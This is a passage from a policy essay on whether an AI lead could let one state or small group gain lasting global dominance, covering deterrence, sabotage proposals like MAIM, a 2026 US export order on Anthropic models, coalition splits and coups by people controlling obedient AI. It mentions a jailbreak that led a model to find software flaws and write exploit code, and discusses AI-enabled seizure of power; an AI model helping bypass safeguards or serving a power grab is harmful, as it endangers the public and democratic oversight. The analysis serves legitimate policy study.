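Recent technical studies are mostly reassuring about whether submarines can stay hidden. In *Seeing Through “Transparent Oceans”*, Sanchez assessed quantum sensors, sensors in space, advanced acoustics and AI. He found that only AI that processes sound from listening devices really improves detection, and only incrementally. This finding conflicts with Pimpale's hopes for satellites.

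Stefanick (2025), in *Undersea nuclear forces*, points out that navies can use new sensors and underwater drones to protect their own submarines as well as to hunt a rival's. According to Winter-Levy, Stefanick expects missile submarines to remain reliable for at least 20 years. Fetter and Sankaran (2024), in *Emerging technologies and challenges to nuclear stability*, similarly find that, for nuclear forces in general, technologies that make weapons easier to track may also improve deception, communication and warning of attack.

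Temporary advantages are still possible. From the 1960s to the 1980s, the US Navy was fairly good at tracking Soviet submarines, which were noisy and had to pass through narrow waters to reach the open ocean. But it never came close to being able to destroy them all at once.

Command systems are harder to judge, because governments keep the systems' weaknesses and defences secret. An attacker would have to stay hidden inside a rival's networks and could not test its malware on them without risking discovery. Even a successful attack might not prevent retaliation. British submarines carry a sealed letter from the prime minister with instructions in case the country has been destroyed, and the Soviet Union built a system meant to trigger retaliation if its leaders were killed. Pimpale himself thinks AI is unlikely to hack a rival's warning systems outright, though it might delay or confuse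 them.

The side firing missiles has an advantage over the side trying to stop them. Winter-Levy cites a possible American defence system that would cost about $3.5 trillion over 20 years and might stop North Korea's missiles, but not Russia's. Fearon expects that if a perfect shield were built, rivals would find ways to deliver weapons without missiles.

All these responses take time. *Preserving security in a world with powerful AI* (2025) warns that governments usually take a very long time to change their strategic forces, so a rival that greatly accelerated its science might find weaknesses faster than they could fix them. Lalwani acknowledges that a fast takeoff could change her conclusion. But the leader would be short of time too, because it would have to build and launch its satellites and interceptors in plain view, while the follower could start with nets and decoys.

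These studies extrapolate from known technologies, so they cannot rule out something that only a superintelligence would think of. Fearon replies that if we may imagine any ability that physics allows, no policy could protect us and there is little left to discuss. He concedes that AI able to control the minds of a rival's commanders would defeat deterrence. Rendall and colleagues are less willing to dismiss such possibilities, and suggest that we may be like gorillas wondering how humans could defeat them. We know too little to call dominance impossible, but that ignorance gives the leading side no reason to expect it. On present evidence, a lead of a few months would not disarm a major nuclear power.

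### What a rival could do before the lead was complete

A follower that feared the leader's dominance could enlarge its nuclear arsenal, steal the leader's AI, sabotage it, or go to war. Theft may be the most attractive choice. Karl Mueller, in the same volume as Fearon, suggests that China's leaders might be content to let the Americans reach AGI first and then put it to better use. Sabotage would then destroy the research they hoped to copy. But a shortage of chips would limit how widely China could use a stolen model.

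A preventive attack is meant to weaken a rival before it becomes too strong, and could range from a hidden cyberattack to missile strikes on data centres. A leader can discourage attacks by protecting its AI projects, threatening to retaliate, or reassuring the rival. Mueller notes that the threat of retaliation is a poor deterrent to an attacker who expects to remain anonymous. An AI industry also has so many weak points that protecting most of them may achieve little.

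Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) tried to turn the threat of sabotage into a source of stability in *Superintelligence Strategy*. They call their proposal Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after the mutual assured destruction of the nuclear age. It works as follows:

1. A state expects that a rival with sole control of superintelligence could destroy or subjugate it, and does not trust promises to the contrary.
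2. It watches for an "intelligence recursion", in which AI carries out AI research with no human involvement, as the likeliest route to such control.
3. It can interfere, because frontier AI needs huge data centres that are hard to hide, and most AI companies have weak security.
4. It threatens sabotage that would grow more severe if the rival carried on, from covert cyberattacks up to physical strikes on data centres.
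5. The rival holds back because it expects its project to fail, and both sides have a reason to negotiate inspections.

Under MAIM, unlike nuclear deterrence, the threatened state acts before it is harmed. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, liken MAIM to attacks on Iran's nuclear programme. They argue that it does not matter whether the leader can identify the saboteur, because the deterrent is the prospect of losing the project.

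Critics doubt that a rival would notice the danger in time. In *Refining MAIM* (2025), published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, David Abecassis argued that a recursion might take only days or weeks. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that most forecasts are for months or years, and that inspections would let states agree on earlier warning signs. But those inspections would have to be in place before the crisis, and rivals have little experience of opening AI laboratories to each other.

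Another difficulty is deciding where to draw red lines. In *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, Wildeford and Delaney point out that a nuclear attack is an unmistakable signal to respond, whereas AI research has no equivalent. If AI automates a little more of the research each month, it is hard to say when a rival should act. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that vague threats can also deter. The United States has never specified exactly which cyberattack would bring a nuclear response, yet no state has taken down the US power grid. The comparison is only partly convincing, because an automated laboratory is harder to notice than a collapsed grid.

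The threat may also fail to give the leader a reason to stop. Iskander Rehman and colleagues at RAND argue that a state that halts its programme loses much the same thing as one whose programme a rival sabotages, so it may as well continue and risk sabotage. This is true of mild sabotage, but a state facing missile strikes would have more to lose by continuing, since halting would let it keep its data centres for ordinary uses and avoid a war.

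The more severe threats are also more likely to escalate. Hendrycks and Khoja say that the danger of escalation comes from the race to superintelligence, and that agreed steps and regular talks would reduce it. They also advise against protecting AI projects so heavily that rivals can no longer disrupt them. A bloc that followed this advice would leave its models easier to steal, which would undermine the lead its export controls are supposed to protect.

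Oscar Delaney, Wildeford's co-author, has put numbers on the argument. Delaney, in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, gives a 70 per cent chance that China will expect to lose nearly all its power if the United States alone has superintelligence. If so, he gives a 60 per cent chance that Chinese attacks will delay American AI by at least six months, and then a 60 per cent chance that the United States will back down. Together these give

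$$0.7 \times 0.6 \times 0.6 \approx 0.25$$

The figures are his personal judgements. They would not imply a 75 per cent chance of American dominance, because one of the main reasons China might not attack is that it expects to catch up.

### How fear could cause a war that dominance would not

A government acts on what it believes about its rival's AI. Suppose it rates the harm of losing its independence at 100 and the harm of a preventive war at 20, and thinks the war would remove the danger. If it believes waiting carries a 30 per cent risk of subjugation, the expected harm of waiting is 30, so war looks like the better choice, even though the true risk might be 1 per cent and the expected harm of waiting only 1.

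Rendall and colleagues explain that such mistakes are likely because inspectors can count missiles and aircraft, but nobody can reliably measure how AI changes the balance of power. Two governments could both expect to win, especially if one did not know that the other had penetrated its computers. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum add in *Against racing to AGI* (2025) that the mere impression that a rival can find a country's nuclear weapons could undermine deterrence. A government that feared losing its weapons might prepare to launch them at the first sign of attack, which would make a false alarm far more dangerous.

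AI could also shorten the time for decisions in a crisis. Several nuclear powers have promised to keep humans in charge of launches, but according to the Arms Control Association's *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror*, they have held no sustained discussions on how to put this into practice.

Rendall and his co-authors see reasons to doubt that a preventive war would happen. Leaders may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, and attacks on data centres may not work. They also find it hard to imagine China or the United States attacking a nuclear power over research that looks harmless. But they note that the United States risked nuclear war over Soviet missiles in Cuba, and think a government might take a similar risk if its rival were visibly going through an intelligence explosion. They worry most about Taiwan, where a dispute over AI chips could aggravate an existing conflict.

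### How a leader could signal restraint

If rivals' fear can cause a war, a leader in AI has a selfish reason to calm that fear. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) considers how the United States could convince its adversaries that it would not use powerful AI to threaten their survival. Partly convincing them could be enough. In the example above, cutting the perceived risk from 30 to 15 per cent would reduce the expected loss from waiting to 15, which is less than the loss from war.

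One method is to make a promise that would harm whoever broke it. For example, a president who publicly pledged to respect other countries' sovereignty would lose credibility by violating the pledge. Patell and Guest see two problems with this. First, a loss of reputation that matters today might seem trivial to a state about to dominate the world, so even an aggressive leader could make the promise and wait until then to break it. Second, a sincere president might have an aggressive successor, or might change once such power came within reach.

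The other method is to make domination difficult or impossible, which they call a foreclosure guarantee. For instance, the United States might train its AI to refuse to help overthrow foreign governments. Delaney suggests that the AI would also have to block attempts to build a replacement without this limit. But rivals would need proof that no unrestricted copy existed, and the United States might not want to accept such a strict constraint.

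Patell and Guest conclude that it would be very hard to reassure an adversary that was certain the United States would soon be able to dominate it. Restraint is more promising while adversaries are unsure that dominance is possible or that the United States wants it. A bloc's promise of restraint might be more believable than one state's if the bloc needed the consent of several governments to use its most powerful systems, because one election could not then reverse the policy.

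### The American nuclear monopoly, 1945 to 1949

The United States was the only country with atomic bombs from July 1945, when it tested the first one, until August 1949, when the Soviet Union tested its own. In those four years, the Soviet Union tightened its hold on eastern Europe and blockaded West Berlin, and the United States never used its monopoly to impose its rule.

The American monopoly on atomic bombs did not guarantee victory over the Soviet Union. The United States had 2 bombs at the end of 1945, 9 a year later and 13 at the end of 1947. Even in 1949, when it had about 170, a committee of American officers under General Hubert Harmon estimated that a planned attack on 70 Soviet cities would cut Soviet industrial capacity by 30 to 40 per cent, but would not by itself force a surrender or stop the Soviet army from advancing into western Europe.

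Politics also stood in the way. Americans wanted their soldiers home, and the armed forces shrank from about 12 million people in 1945 to 1.5 million in 1947. A few people, including the philosopher Bertrand Russell, argued for threatening the Soviet Union with war while it had no bombs, but President Truman rejected preventive war. American officials also thought they had more time. In July 1949 the CIA thought the first Soviet bomb would most likely come in mid-1953, but the Soviets tested one in August 1949. Spies had helped them, and the bomb closely copied an American design.

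In June 1946 the United States offered to give up its nuclear monopoly. Its delegate, Bernard Baruch, proposed an international authority that would control all dangerous nuclear work, from uranium mining onwards, and inspect every country. No state would be able to veto the punishment of violators. Once these controls were working, the United States would stop making bombs and dispose of those it had.

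The Soviet Union wanted the opposite order, with a ban on the bomb first and inspections later. Under Baruch's plan, it would have had to open its territory and halt its own programme while the Americans still had bombs. Even after giving them up, the Americans would have known how to make more. The Soviet Union also refused to give up its veto in the United Nations, where most members sided with the United States. The United States would not disarm based on a promise it could not check. Ten of the twelve members of the UN Atomic Energy Commission approved the plan in December 1946, but the Soviet Union and Poland abstained, and the plan was never adopted.

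A similar dispute over who should give way first could prevent an agreement on AI. In other respects the comparison is less reliable, and the differences make dominance harder to achieve than it was in 1945. Today's main follower already has nuclear weapons, whereas the Soviet Union had to rely on its army. A follower can also reach the leader's data centres with cyberattacks or missiles, while the Soviet Union could not reach American bomb factories. The lead in AI is now a few months, so it would amount to four years of ordinary progress only if AI made research many times faster.

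Unlike atomic bombs, AI helps researchers develop better versions of itself. If this feedback is strong enough, the leader's advantage could grow instead of fading as the American nuclear monopoly did. Rivals might also find it harder to judge what the leader's technology could do. After Hiroshima every government knew what an atomic bomb could do, but there may be no comparable demonstration of superintelligence before a follower has to decide whether to fight.

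## How a coalition could narrow to a single power

If a bloc overcame its rivals, its members would still have to settle who controlled its AI. The country that hosts the best models could make the others depend on it. Some members might break away and outgrow the rest. A few people might also seize power in the leading country and so gain control of the bloc's AI.

### The host country's hold over its allies

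An ally that uses an American model usually rents it over the internet without holding the weights. Any government that can give orders to the developer can therefore cut the ally off, keep the newest model from it, or set conditions on its use. The ally would be safer from this with its own copy of the weights and enough chips to run the model, but every extra copy gives rival spies another place to steal the weights from.

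The strength of this hold depends on how good the next-best model is. If progress is slow, losing access to the best model matters little to a country with a substitute that is three months behind. When progress is very fast, a three-month lag makes the substitute far less capable, and a country that relied on the host's AI to run its banks and defend its networks could hardly refuse the host's demands.

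William MacAskill and Rose Hadshar follow this thought to its limit in Forethought's *AGI and World Government* (2026), a short note that they describe as work in progress. They argue that the first project to build AGI could become a world government without anyone having planned it:

1. The project has to decide whose instructions its AGI will follow. The obvious choice is the project's own governing board.
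2. An intelligence explosion turns the AGI into superintelligence before anyone else catches up.
3. The project can then automate nearly the whole economy, disarm other military powers and stop anyone else from building superintelligence.
4. The board decides what happens to the world next, including whether to hand power back.

The third step is the most doubtful, since a rival's submarines might survive. MacAskill and Hadshar accept that the outcome depends on how fast the intelligence explosion is, how long it lasts, and how far the project can get without outside suppliers.

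They think a private company is the least likely to end up in this position, because its own government is stronger and would step in once the company became very powerful. They expect the government's takeover to be hasty and to exclude other countries. If so, allies that wait for American companies to build AGI may have to deal with a US government project in which they have no say. In June 2026 the US government showed how quickly it could intervene.

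### The American order of June 2026

On 9 June Anthropic released two versions of the same model. Fable 5 was for the public and had strong safeguards against use in cyberattacks. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to selected organisations in Project Glasswing, a programme for finding and fixing flaws in important software.

Three days later, Anthropic received a letter from the US Commerce Department requiring it to get a licence before giving any foreign person access to either model. Kahn (2026) reported in *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models* that the requirement applied to foreigners living in the United States, including Anthropic's own employees. The law firm HSF Kramer says the company had 90 minutes to comply. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it shut off both models for everyone, including Americans. Its older models stayed available.

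Officials told Anthropic that they had learned of a jailbreak, a way of wording requests that gets around a model's safeguards. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), researchers at Amazon had used it to make Fable 5 identify several software flaws and write code showing how to exploit one of them.

The Commerce Department relied on two legal powers, which the law firm Mayer Brown examined in *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). A 2018 law lets the department place interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security. A separate rule lets it require a licence when an export might reach the military intelligence services of countries such as China and Russia. Nobody had previously used these powers to require a licence for every foreigner in every country. The department also treated use of a model over the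 internet as an export, although its published advice at the time was that remote access to software was not one. An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued to overturn the order.

The leaders of the G7 countries met in Evian, France, the following week. Britain asked for an exemption and the United States refused, according to DW's *US curbs Anthropic AI access, raising global concerns* (2026). The EU also sought one, according to Chandler's *Anthropic’s Fable 5 Withdrawal Underscores Importance and Difficulty of ‘sovereign AI’ Strategies* (2026). City AM reported in *Trump to reject UK plea over Anthropic ban* that American officials had indicated that if they relaxed the order, they would probably do so for the whole world rather than for one ally.

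President Macron warned that France would not buy models that Washington could switch off overnight, and some European politicians described this American power as a "kill switch". The Indian prime minister, Narendra Modi, called for "broad and inclusive" access to American AI.

On 26 June the Commerce Department exempted Mythos 5 from the order for certain "trusted partners", their foreign employees and Anthropic's own foreign staff. The partners were all American, according to Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026). The department lifted the whole order on 30 June, and access returned the next day.

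| Date | Fable 5 | Mythos 5 |
|---|---|---|
| 9 June | Public, worldwide | Glasswing partners |
| 12 June | Nobody | Nobody |
| 26 June | Nobody | Approved American organisations |
| 1 July | Public, worldwide | Approved American organisations, with foreign partners still waiting |

Anthropic had meanwhile trained a new filter that it says blocks the reported technique in more than 99 per cent of cases. It also promised the government earlier access to new models, quick warnings about serious jailbreaks, and computing power for the government's own tests.

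### Whether the order was justified

The US government had good reason to worry about Mythos. Anthropic says the model can find and exploit software flaws better than all but the most skilled human experts. Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, found in April that an earlier version was the first AI to complete its 32-step simulated attack on a computer network. If a foreign intelligence service could unlock such abilities through Fable 5, it might break into power grids or hospitals before anyone fixed the flaws. The government could respond to that risk much sooner with a letter to one company than with a new regulation.

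Anthropic had also made the government's case easier by saying that an earlier Mythos model was too dangerous for general release. Kahn quotes a security researcher who said that if a company keeps describing its product as a munition, people will eventually take it at its word. Anthropic agrees that governments should be able to block unsafe releases, but wants the law to set out a transparent process for doing so.

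This jailbreak seems to have been minor. When Anthropic repeated the test, every model it tried could produce the same exploit code, including its own much weaker Haiku 4.5 and the Chinese open-weight model Kimi K2.7. Anthropic stood to benefit from this result, but outsiders can check it because anyone can download Kimi. Officials had to act before they had that comparison, but they could have asked for it in the following days, and the order lasted more than two weeks.

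Nationality was also a poor test of who was dangerous. The order barred a British engineer defending a hospital network but would have let an American criminal keep access. Dean Ball, a former Trump adviser on AI, pointed out that the same administration favoured selling advanced AI chips to China. Chatham House adds that keeping a finished model from allies does not slow development of the next one, and leaves them less able to prepare for attacks that would affect everyone.

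The episode matters for relations within a bloc because one government cut off all its allies in an evening, without giving them a vote, and then turned down a request from one of the closest. The company, the model weights and most of the data centres were American, which allowed Washington to do this.

The order is much weaker evidence of whether the United States could make its allies obey. The allies lost access to models that were three days old, so few organisations can have depended on them. They kept Anthropic's older models and those of its competitors. Americans lost access too. Washington also seems to have asked its allies for nothing in return, so nobody learned what they would have conceded.

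Cutting off allies was also expensive. Anthropic was earning almost $47 billion a year, and its value depends on selling its best models worldwide. A Deutsche Bank analyst quoted in Axios' *Anthropic export ban sounds alarms for AI industry* warned that customers cannot rely on something a government might switch off. Washington therefore has a reason not to cut allies off as long as American AI companies need foreign customers. That reason would weaken if AI made the American economy grow so fast that foreign sales hardly mattered.

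### Allied access since June

The US government has kept a say in who gets new American models. In July, sources told CNBC that Anthropic and OpenAI now needed the government's approval for which partners receive their most powerful cybersecurity models, according to The Next Web's *The White House is now deciding who gets access*. A White House official replied that the government does not approve releases and that companies take part voluntarily.

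The official was right about the formal policy. An executive order of 2 June invites developers to submit advanced models for up to 30 days of government review before release, and expressly rules out compulsory licensing. But two weeks after the letter to Anthropic, OpenAI limited the first release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request, and it released the model widely only after the government agreed. The Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* argues that the threat of another such letter makes the review compulsory in practice. The think tank firmly opposes the administration, but HSF Kramer, which advises companies, also doubts that they are free to refuse.

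The administration settled the details of the review in August but did not publish them. TechCentral.ie reported in *Trump admin to review ‘closed’ AI models before release* (2026) that the review applies only to closed models.

Britain was soon affected when Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 on 1 September without first giving it to the AI Security Institute. This was the first time a developer had withheld a major model from the institute before launch, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports*. The EU's cybersecurity agency began testing the older Mythos 5 that month, after long negotiations.

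Later in September, Politico reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to keep new models from the British institute until American officials had tested them. The official reason was to make sure American systems were secure before partners received the models (Stan, 2026, *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*). That is a reasonable precaution if a model can find flaws in American networks, and the request was only for a delay. But under this arrangement, the United States repairs its own systems while its allies are still waiting for the models.

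The administration had dropped the request by 11 October, according to a Telegraph report that The Straits Times relayed in *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026). On 1 December the institute published *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026), a study of OpenAI models with their cyber safeguards switched off. Ordinary customers cannot get such access, so Britain is again a privileged partner.

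The coalition has no guarantee of remaining one. The review framework was still unpublished in mid-October, so allies could not plan around it. *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) lists among the unknowns whether the framework stops companies from sharing models with foreign governments. Conner also wrote the Center for American Progress analysis, so the two criticisms are not independent, but the framework's secrecy is not in dispute.

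The institute offers good safety testing in return, and Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher, says it has more capacity than its American counterpart. The United States would lose that testing if it shut the British out, which may be one reason it changed course.

### How part of a bloc could break away

A bloc might also split. In his essay on outgrowing the world, Davidson imagines 100 people who each control 1 per cent of the economy. If larger economies grow faster, 51 of them could form a trading bloc and outgrow the other 49 until the 49 hardly mattered. Then 26 of the 51 could do the same to the remaining 25, and so on. People who foresaw this might refuse to join the first bloc for fear of being dropped from a later one.

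A smaller case shows when they would refuse. Suppose four equal countries each have 25 per cent of the world economy. Three of them outgrow the fourth and have a third each, then two of those outgrow the third and have half each. A country that joins the first group of three without knowing who will be dropped next has a two-thirds chance of ending up with half the world and a one-third chance of ending up with nothing. Its average share is

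$$\tfrac{2}{3} \times 50\% + \tfrac{1}{3} \times 0\% \approx 33\%$$

This is more than the 25 per cent it started with, so a government would join if it cared only about the average, but not if it regarded irrelevance as a catastrophe.

If the countries were equal in size, the process would end with two, because neither would have more than half. Real countries are unequal, which makes it easier for one to end up as the only power. The United States accounts for 25 of the 50.5 percentage points of world output in Davidson's bloc, so it would need only one partner to have a majority of the bloc. With Japan's 4 points, the two would have 29 points against 21.5 for the rest of the bloc. The US economy would be about six times the size of Japan's and could then outgrow it in turn, so two splits would be enough to go from a broad alliance to one country.

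Davidson gives four reasons why fear of this might not stop a bloc from forming:

- **Risk-taking.** Members may accept the danger, as plotters do when they stage a coup and thereby make a later coup against themselves more likely.
- **Ideology.** A shared belief such as democracy may hold the members together, and no smaller group among them is likely to have a comparable cause.
- **Credible commitments.** Members may use AI to bind themselves never to split.
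- **Government power.** If a single country outgrows the world, its government can stop any part of it from breaking away.

He finds ideology and government power the most convincing. But government power protects only a country that is already acting alone, so it does not reassure the members of an alliance. It also gives the largest member a reason to prefer acting alone from the start.

The appeal to ideology looks weaker after June 2026. The Commerce Department's ban applied to British and French users as well as Chinese ones, because it covered all foreigners, and Britain got no exemption despite its shared democratic values. Those values may still have helped make the ban short and unpopular, and a temporary security order is very different from a plan to leave allies behind.

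Nobody has yet built AI that could enforce a promise between states. Each member of the coalition would need proof that the others had no unrestricted copy of the AI. An American promise of restraint to China would face the same obstacle.

A split would also hurt whoever left. If the United States and Japan left together, for example, they would lack Dutch lithography machines and Taiwanese foundries. A breakaway group would do better to include the main chipmaking countries, each of which could bargain for protection against being dropped next. The danger of a split is therefore greatest after the leader has learned to make its own chips.

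### How a few people could seize the leading country

Seizing a government normally requires many people to cooperate. Soldiers have to follow orders, officials have to keep services running, and any of them may refuse. In August 1991, a coup in Moscow collapsed partly because an elite unit refused to storm the Russian parliament.

AI could remove this safeguard if it did the work of soldiers and officials and obeyed whoever controlled it. Davidson thinks a small group that automated the government and much of the economy with obedient AI could gain more control over the United States than anyone has ever had. If that group also controlled the bloc's best models, it would have the same power over every ally that the host country has.

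Such a coup would also make economic dominance more likely. Davidson thinks many Americans would object to shutting other democracies out of trade, but a group that had seized power to serve its own ambitions would not need to persuade them. It could ban the exports that spread technology to other countries and ignore the companies that lost business.

A coup could also begin inside a company. MacAskill and Hadshar warn that a privately built AGI might follow the instructions of the chief executive, who could then outwit the board or ignore it. Even if the company's normal rules held, its largest shareholders would have powers that nobody elected them to use.

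They recommend giving several governments real control over the first AGI project, so that others can resist if one turns authoritarian. Those governments would need to be able to stop the AI from acting. If they only rented access, as allies do now, they could protest and cancel their subscriptions but not stop it. A coalition of democracies would face this risk too. They cite a survey in which 31 per cent of people in the countries most likely to join such a project thought rule by a strong leader or the military would be a good way to govern.

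A dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon shows the stakes of deciding whom AI should obey. The Pentagon wanted contracts that let it use AI models for "any lawful purpose", while Anthropic sought exceptions for autonomous weapons and mass surveillance of Americans. In February 2026 President Trump told federal agencies to stop using the company's models, and in March the Pentagon declared Anthropic a risk to military supply chains. Anthropic is fighting the Pentagon's decision in court.

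The government and the AI company can each present itself as the safeguard. A company that refuses some orders makes it harder for a government to misuse AI against its own citizens. But a company that decides what the armed forces may do takes over part of an elected government's job, as the computer scientist Pedro Domingos complained to DW. Courts and legislatures could limit what the government may order, while outside inspectors could check that a company had not trained its models to serve its own leaders.

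The secrecy of the American review system could also help one party hold on to power. The Center for American Progress points out that, without public rules, an administration could name its own party's national committee a trusted partner before an election and leave out the opposition's. Nobody has shown that this has happened. But exclusive access to the strongest models would help anyone planning to stay in power illegally, and it would be hard to detect if officials chose the recipients in private.

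For now, people do the work of armies and ministries, and American courts and elections constrain the president. The risk that a small group takes power will grow as governments hand that work to AI, whether or not they have defeated a foreign rival. An alliance could therefore win its contest with China and still end up ruled by a small group in one member state.

### What allies could do

Allies have leverage because the United States cannot make frontier AI chips without them. MacAskill and Hadshar suggest that other countries could threaten to withhold essential chipmaking components unless the leader gave them its model weights. The Netherlands and Taiwan, home to ASML and TSMC, have the strongest position. South Korea's is weaker because the United States has its own memory maker, Micron.

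Cutting off chip supplies would take time to have an effect, since chips already installed would keep running. Suppose American AI compute would otherwise double every year. After two months of a complete halt, the United States would have 11 per cent less compute than it would have had with normal supplies. After a year, it would have 50 per cent less. Allies could therefore exert substantial pressure during a slow transition, but very little during an intelligence explosion that lasted a few months. They would have to make their demands early, while the United States still needed more chips from them.

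Carrying out the threat would also endanger the suppliers. Taiwan and South Korea depend on the United States for their defence, and Washington claims authority over many foreign goods made with American technology. It could also respond by cutting off access to its AI models, as it did in June. The threat would be more believable if several suppliers made it together, but they have no institution through which to agree on one.

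Another option is to build their own frontier models. Clemens Fuest, who heads the German economic research institute ifo, responded to the June order by calling for more European data centres, chip factories and power supplies. He estimates that Europe has less than 5 per cent of the world's AI infrastructure.

A wider group would have better prospects. Together, the countries other than the United States and China have more AI compute than China, whose developers have stayed within months of the frontier. If these countries pooled their chips, they might stay as close. But the chips are spread across dozens of countries, American companies own some of the chips, and China has many more experienced developers than most members of such a group. The group would also have to keep buying American-designed chips under American licences. It would still be harder to cut off than countries that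 rent AI models, because losing future chip supplies would take much longer to hurt it than losing access to a rented model.

The quickest alternative is to download a Chinese model. Martin Chorzempa of the Peterson Institute, a research group in Washington, told Axios that fear of American shutdowns gives open models a big advantage. Neither the United States nor China can recall weights that another country has already copied. Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot released in July 2026, matched or beat the best American public models on at least one independent benchmark. David Sacks, formerly President Trump's chief adviser on AI, warned that the United States would lose the race if it burdened its own companies with rules that others ignored.

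A downloaded model is a better defence against a shutdown than against a leader that pulls far ahead. Britain's AI Security Institute found that two leading Chinese open-weight models were about as good at cyber tasks as closed models released four to seven months earlier, down from a gap of six to ten months through most of 2025. An ally could run its hospitals and offices on such a model, but could not count on it to find the flaws that the newest American model can exploit. The ally would also depend on Chinese companies continuing to release the weights of their best models, and Alibaba did not release the weights of its newest flagship when it launched the model in November 2026.

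## Whether a dominant power could make its rule permanent

A government that had overcome its rivals, or a small group that had seized that government, would still have to keep power. Ciliberti (2025), in *On the Life Cycle of Empires*, examined 168 empires from the past five thousand years. They lasted 298 years on average, and only about five lasted more than a thousand. Their lifespans fit a collapse risk of about 0.34 per cent a year, whatever the empire's age.

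Even a small yearly risk adds up. If the chance of collapse is $r$ each year, the chance of lasting $t$ years is $(1-r)^t$.

| Yearly risk of collapse | Chance of lasting 100 years | 1,000 years | 10,000 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 37% | Under 0.01% | Practically none |
| 0.34% (average empire) | 71% | 3% | Practically none |
| 0.1% | 90% | 37% | Under 0.01% |
| 0.01% | 99% | 90% | 37% |

To have a 90 per cent chance of lasting a thousand years, a dominant power would need a yearly risk of collapse about one-thirtieth of the average empire's. States do not seem to become safer with age. An analysis of two databases of past states, described on the website Resilience, found that the risk of ending rose over the first two centuries and then stayed high. A power that wanted permanent rule would therefore have to remove the causes of collapse.

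### What ended past regimes, and what AI might change

Autocratic regimes usually survive a ruler's death in office, at least in the short term. Erica Frantz and Andrea Kendall-Taylor studied all 79 dictators who died in office between 1946 and 2012. In 87 per cent of cases the regime remained intact through the following year, according to *When dictators die, stability reigns* (2016). Even where power centred on one man, the figure was about 80 per cent, a researcher said in Meduza's *A very grim portrait* (2023). One reason may be that these rulers had time to entrench their systems. They had been in power for 16 years on average, compared with seven for autocrats who left in other ways, according to the political science website Good Authority.

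The economist Bryan Caplan nevertheless argues in *The Totalitarian Threat*, a chapter of Bostrom and Cirkovic's *Global Catastrophic Risks* (2008), that succession is the main weakness of totalitarian states, which try to control every part of life. The Soviet regime survived Stalin, but his successor Khrushchev released most of the slave labourers, and the reforms of a later leader, Gorbachev, brought the system down. The Chinese regime survived Mao, but Deng Xiaoping then moved it towards a market economy. A count of surviving regimes after one year misses such changes, because a regime can outlive its founder by decades and still abandon his aims.

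AI might remove the need for a successor. William MacAskill, in Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), imagines Stalin uploading his mind to a computer, or training an AGI to imitate him closely, and filling the Politburo, the police and the army with copies. Medicine might also stop ageing. None of this is possible today, and the copies might fight each other, since each would want power as much as Stalin did. An AI that enforces written rules is a more plausible substitute for an heir.

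Revolts and mutinies work because rulers need people. *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) argues that states serve human interests largely because they depend on citizens for labour, taxes and military service. Governments funded by oil revenue depend on their citizens less, and can use the money to keep elites and the army loyal. AI workers and soldiers could make any government less dependent on its citizens in the same way. AIs might also be easier to keep loyal than people. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* suggests that a regime could save a snapshot of a perfectly loyal model and keep replacing its AI workforce with fresh copies.

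Sources agree less about surveillance. According to 80,000 Hours' *Risks of stable totalitarianism*, surveillance could make resistance impossible to organise. Caplan expects it to add little, because communist rule was very secure even while Stalin and Mao were starving millions. After Stalin, the Soviet state kept people afraid by jailing only a few thousand dissidents a year. In Caplan's account, the doubters who mattered were senior party members who hid their views. If he is right, replacing officials with AI would protect a regime better than using AI for surveillance, because the regime would no longer have to promote people whose thoughts it could not read.

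*Algorithmic A-Legality* (2025) reaches the opposite conclusion, that AI will make authoritarian states less secure in the long run. It argues that a state cannot punish an AI agent as it would a person, and that the agent's loyalty to nation or party is only simulated. Automation would also leave many citizens redundant and resentful. Their resentment might matter little if the state no longer needed their work or military service. Unreliable AI is a more serious problem. When one regiment mutinies, a government can send another, but if every robot soldier runs the same model, a flaw in its loyalty could affect the whole army at once.

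Of the possible causes of collapse, a world power would most clearly remove outside rivals, since by definition it would have none. Ciliberti suspects that large empires usually fall to rare outside shocks, such as a massive invasion or a climate crisis. Rivals also do damage without invading. Caplan describes a dilemma for totalitarian governments. If they cut themselves off from freer countries, they fell behind economically and militarily. If they stayed in contact, their own officials saw that people abroad were richer and happier, and lost faith in the system. A totalitarian world government would avoid this dilemma, and could let its economy stagnate for centuries without being overtaken.

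Economic decline is therefore less dangerous to a ruler without competitors. Caplan notes that the Soviet and Chinese reforms began when conditions were comparatively good, after much worse periods had not destabilized the regimes. AI might also forecast droughts and epidemics in time for a ruler to manage them, and report bad news that frightened officials would conceal. But better information helps only if the ruler accepts it, and in 1941 Stalin ignored overwhelming evidence that Germany was about to invade.

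Caplan estimates a 5 per cent chance that a totalitarian world government will emerge within a thousand years and then last for at least a thousand more. His estimate is 0.1 per cent if the number of independent countries does not fall, and 25 per cent if it falls to one. These are guesses, and in 2008 the technologies that worried him most were brain scans, genetic screening and life extension. He doubted that a bloc of nations could keep a breakthrough in AI to itself long enough to subjugate everyone else. Still, he relies heavily on foreign competition to keep tyranny temporary, as the 250-fold gap between his two conditional estimates shows.

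Beliefs also change as one generation replaces another. MacAskill thinks a future ruler could prevent this by designing the population. Most minds in such a society would probably be AIs with preferences chosen by their makers, and parents or governments might eventually choose children's preferences too. Such a dictatorship might need no secret police, because its subjects would sincerely support it. Some people, such as religious zealots, might even make themselves unable to doubt their beliefs. Companies already try to shape the values of AI models, with mixed success, but nobody knows how to do the same to a child, so this is the most speculative of the changes.

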